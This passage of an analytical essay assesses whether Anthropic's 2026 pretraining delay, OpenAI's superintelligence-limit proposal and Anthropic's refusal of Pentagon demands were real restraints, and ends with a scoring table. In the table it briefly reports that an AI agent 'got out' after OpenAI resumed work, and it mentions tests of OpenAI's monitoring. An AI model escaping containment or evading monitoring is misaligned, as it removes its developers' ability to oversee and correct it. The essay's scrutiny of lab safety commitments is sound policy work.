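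Anthropic's trial has a 14-day wait aimed at research, about a sixth to a quarter as long as the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposed for everyone else. If the company usually spends two weeks testing a new model before its researchers rely on it, the wait changes nothing. Anthropic could make the trial more informative by publishing how long this testing took for its last few models.

### One delay or two

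The prospectus and the November essay may describe the same delay. Both say that Anthropic delayed pretraining for a new frontier model by more than a month because it needed to protect its weights, though the essay also gives alignment as a reason. But the prospectus described a delay in October, whereas the essay says that training had been due to start in November.

The dates are compatible. If the delay is close to the six-week minimum, training had been due to start around 20 November, six weeks before 1 January. Anthropic could have decided by 26 October to postpone it and told investors then.

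One delay seems more likely than two, though Anthropic could easily settle the question. If there was one, Anthropic disclosed it more than three weeks before its shares began trading on 19 November, and the essay mostly added a date, a second reason and a list of measures. In that case, the company did not hide the delay until it had investors' money, and the essay does not describe a new sacrifice. If there were two, Anthropic held back training for at least ten weeks in total, which is considerably better evidence of restraint.

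### The case that Anthropic meant it

If METR is right that Anthropic's pace has doubled, losing six weeks of work would now set the company back as much as losing 12 weeks did before, which strengthens Amodei's point that six weeks is a large part of a short lead. Zvi judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had struggled in the third quarter compared with OpenAI, so Anthropic was not far ahead of its rivals when it did this.

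The delay also came with measures that are hard to fake. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. A company that wanted only publicity could have announced the delay and left those people where they were. According to Mathur, Anthropic has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and begun replacing outside software with its own. Anthropic would not recover what it has spent on these changes by ending the delay early.

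Amodei's figure of 18,000 fixed security issues is less useful. It doesn't show how many were serious or how many remain, and he said the number was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry.

Legal liability makes it more likely that the delay happened. Since the listing, a false public statement by the chief executive that misleads the market can lead to a lawsuit, just as a false prospectus can. False forecasts are less likely to lead to liability than false statements of fact, so Anthropic took more risk by stating that it had delayed training than by suggesting that it might extend the delay. Liability is weaker evidence of the reason for the delay. If late chips had caused it, calling it a safety measure would also be misleading, but an investor would find that much harder to prove.

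Employees are another check. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Jacob Young argued that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead, someone inside would probably expose it. Another commenter, Afterimage, thought a fake pause would lose trust for very little gain, unless the company believed it was within months of building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The exception matters because that is when other people would most need the promise to hold.

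### The case that it was tactical

A third commenter, Archimedes, suggested less flatteringly that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and be using its computers for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving customers all compete for the same chips, so a gap between pretraining runs could be normal. By announcing the gap, the company could present it as a concession without giving anything up.

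Nobody outside has published evidence that would rule this out. Such evidence presumably exists, because a company has to reserve computers and assign staff months before a run of this size. The delay was real if those plans show a November start and the reserved chips then went to security and alignment work. If the chips went straight to improving the existing models, the company at best changed the order of its work. METR's embedded team might be able to see such records, and a short statement from it would be more useful than another essay.

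Even during a real delay to pretraining, researchers can keep improving their methods, and a run that begins six weeks later can use what they have learned. The loss is therefore probably smaller than six weeks of progress. It was smaller still because OpenAI had paused too. RogerDearnaley, a commenter who defends Anthropic's strategy, estimated that safety problems in the autumn had slowed OpenAI by about the same amount. If so, Anthropic lost little ground to the rival it most needed to worry about.

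The timing gives critics another argument. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic called for an industry slowdown on 4 June, days after it had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares. The November essay appeared 11 days after the listing, which had raised a record $81 billion, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). By then Anthropic had the money but faced criticism from its oldest supporters. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that it was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the listing.

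But given the company's calendar in 2026, almost any announcement date would have looked suspect. An announcement before the listing would have looked like advertising for the shares, and one in the spring would have looked like a response to the removal of its pause pledge.

The contrast between what Anthropic told investors and the public is more troubling. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that an earlier draft of the prospectus called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases necessary to stay competitive. Zvi reads the final version as saying that Anthropic would not pace the frontier by itself, and that its business depends on "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. A month later, Amodei asked lawmakers for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

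The two positions are compatible if Anthropic expects to speed up its research with AI while keeping people in control of it. They are also compatible if the company wants the limits only when they apply to everyone, as Amodei has said. In either case, a reader of the prospectus would expect short pauses that don't weaken Anthropic's competitive position, and the company has announced pauses of that kind.

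Anthropic's products show no sign of a wider slowdown. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that the delay does not affect the models now on sale. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company kept releasing models in the months before the hold, including updates to its strongest ones. Amodei nevertheless wrote that holding back models had caused "costly delays". Outsiders could test that claim if Anthropic named a model that was ready and the date it would otherwise have gone on sale.

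The share of research computing that a company gives to safety is a better check than any of these arguments. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's share was 6% in a sample week in July. If the staff moves are as substantial as they sound, the share for a week in January should be clearly higher. A company that wanted outsiders to believe in the delay could publish that figure without revealing anything about its methods.

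### Why the share price proves little

The 7% rise in Anthropic's shares on 30 November is weak evidence that the delay cost nothing, though critics took it as proof. The shares were also joining a stock index that day, and funds that track the index had to buy them regardless of what the chief executive had written that morning. Rumours had circulated over the weekend that Anthropic had found ways to break encryption with AI, though Nolan describes them as unconfirmed and disputed. And if the delay was the one in the prospectus, investors had known about it for five weeks.

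The size of the rise also suggests that it had another cause. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.3 trillion, so a 7% rise was about $90 billion. The company's revenue over an average six weeks of the third quarter was less than $8 billion. A short delay to one future model could hardly change the company's value by $90 billion in either direction.

Even a price movement caused only by the delay would be weak evidence of intent. If investors expected Anthropic to gain more from the added trust of regulators and large customers than it lost in sales, the price would rise whether the company was sincere or tactical.

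### OpenAI's statement of the same day

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman published their own statement. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The limits could rise as safeguards improve, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

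Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* lists the objections to OpenAI's plan. OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen if one did not. Its perplexity figures come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that the measure is hard to compare between companies. The plan relies on agreement among the companies, whereas Amodei's gives the decision to public agencies or licensed testers with the power to block a model.

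The statement contains almost no commitments that OpenAI could break. The exception is its promise to publish its perplexity figures over time. Rivals would like to see those figures, and anyone could notice if they stopped appearing. The rest of the statement is useful mainly for predicting what OpenAI will do. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, and complained that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether rivals do the same. This may well be true, and it also gives OpenAI a reason to refuse to pause alone next time.

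Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Zvi objected that Amodei gives no reason to think the company would notice if that were true. Anthropic also has strong commercial reasons not to reach that conclusion, and no outsider can tell when it has.

### A refusal under threat

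Companies announced all these pauses to audiences that wanted them, but Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested whether the company would keep a restraint that the Pentagon wanted removed.

In 2025 Anthropic won a defence contract worth up to $200 million. Its terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Early in 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that the company allow every lawful use, and set a deadline of 27 February. He threatened to label the company a risk to the military supply chain if it refused, or to use emergency powers to compel its cooperation. These threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the military needed it.

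Amodei refused the day before the deadline. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label, which usually applies to suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Altman said it contained the same two prohibitions, but OpenAI had accepted a clause allowing all lawful uses and had to add more explicit language on surveillance after criticism. OpenAI's agreement shows that a company could choose a response with milder consequences than those Anthropic faced.

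The contract was a small part of what Anthropic risked. Its executives told a court that the label could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, because other firms that work for the military might have to drop Claude. The company's revenue for all of 2025 had been about $4.6 billion. Its revenue instead grew, reaching $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But Amodei could not have counted on that growth in February, so an observer should judge the refusal by the loss he had reason to expect.

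The refusal had benefits too. Claude rose to the top of Apple's American download chart, and employees at rival companies signed letters of support. Anthropic might also have lost some of its own staff if it had given way. Conviction may therefore not have been the only motive, but the refusal shows that Anthropic, for whatever mixture of reasons, valued the limits more than the government's business and goodwill.

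The limits are also narrower than some praise for them implied. Anthropic accepted most military uses of Claude. It objected to fully autonomous weapons because today's models are not reliable enough, not because it thinks such weapons are always wrong, so that limit could lapse as models improve. Surveillance was the deeper disagreement. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* pointed readers to an article by Shakeel Hashim, who argued that the prospect of AI-enabled mass surveillance made the fight about much more than Anthropic.

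In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures as probable retaliation. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate version of the label while it considered the case. The dispute was still unresolved in October, when the company listed the Pentagon among the risks in its prospectus (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

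Anthropic's new scaling policy, which dropped the old pause pledge, took effect on 24 February, three days before Hegseth's deadline. In one week the same executives gave up one well-known promise and defended another at considerable risk. The difference probably lies in the promises. The military limits named two specific uses, and an opponent had to ask openly for the limits to be removed. Keeping them lost Anthropic customers but not its place at the frontier, which a long unilateral pause would have lost. How a company treats one promise is therefore a poor guide to how it will treat another that threatens something it values more.

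### The restraints compared

The scores below run from 0 (none or very weak) to 3 (strong) and are rough judgements from public evidence. A high score for the exit condition means the test is clear and the company has little room to interpret it.

| Restraint | Cost to the company | Outside verification | Exit condition | Survival under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August halt and held run | 2: its largest planned run waited | 0: only its own account | 0: its own judgement | 1: it resumed, and another agent got out within 23 days |
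| OpenAI's September pause | 2: broad, but of unknown length | 1: outsiders tested its monitoring in October | 0: OpenAI's own confidence | Unknown: no public restart date |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld | 2: a nearly finished product | 2: anyone can see whether it is on sale | 1: a testable fault, but OpenAI sets the pass mark | Too early to score |
| Anthropic's summer halt | 1: some training, while releases continued | 1: METR agreed to review the incidents | 0: its own judgement | 1: lifted in part, with little to test it |
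| Anthropic's pretraining delay | 2: up to six weeks or more of a short lead | 1: legal liability, but no public plan to compare | 1: a January date that it can move | Too early to score |
| Anthropic's hold on general release | 1: "costly", by its own account | 2: releases are public | 1: better classifiers, by its own standard | Too early to score |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | 0 or 1: it may match normal testing time | 0: research use is internal | 2: a fixed period | Too early to score |
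| Anthropic's limits on military use | 3: it risked billions in revenue | 3: the opponent confirmed the refusal | 2: no end date, though one limit depends on reliability | 3: it held against direct threats |
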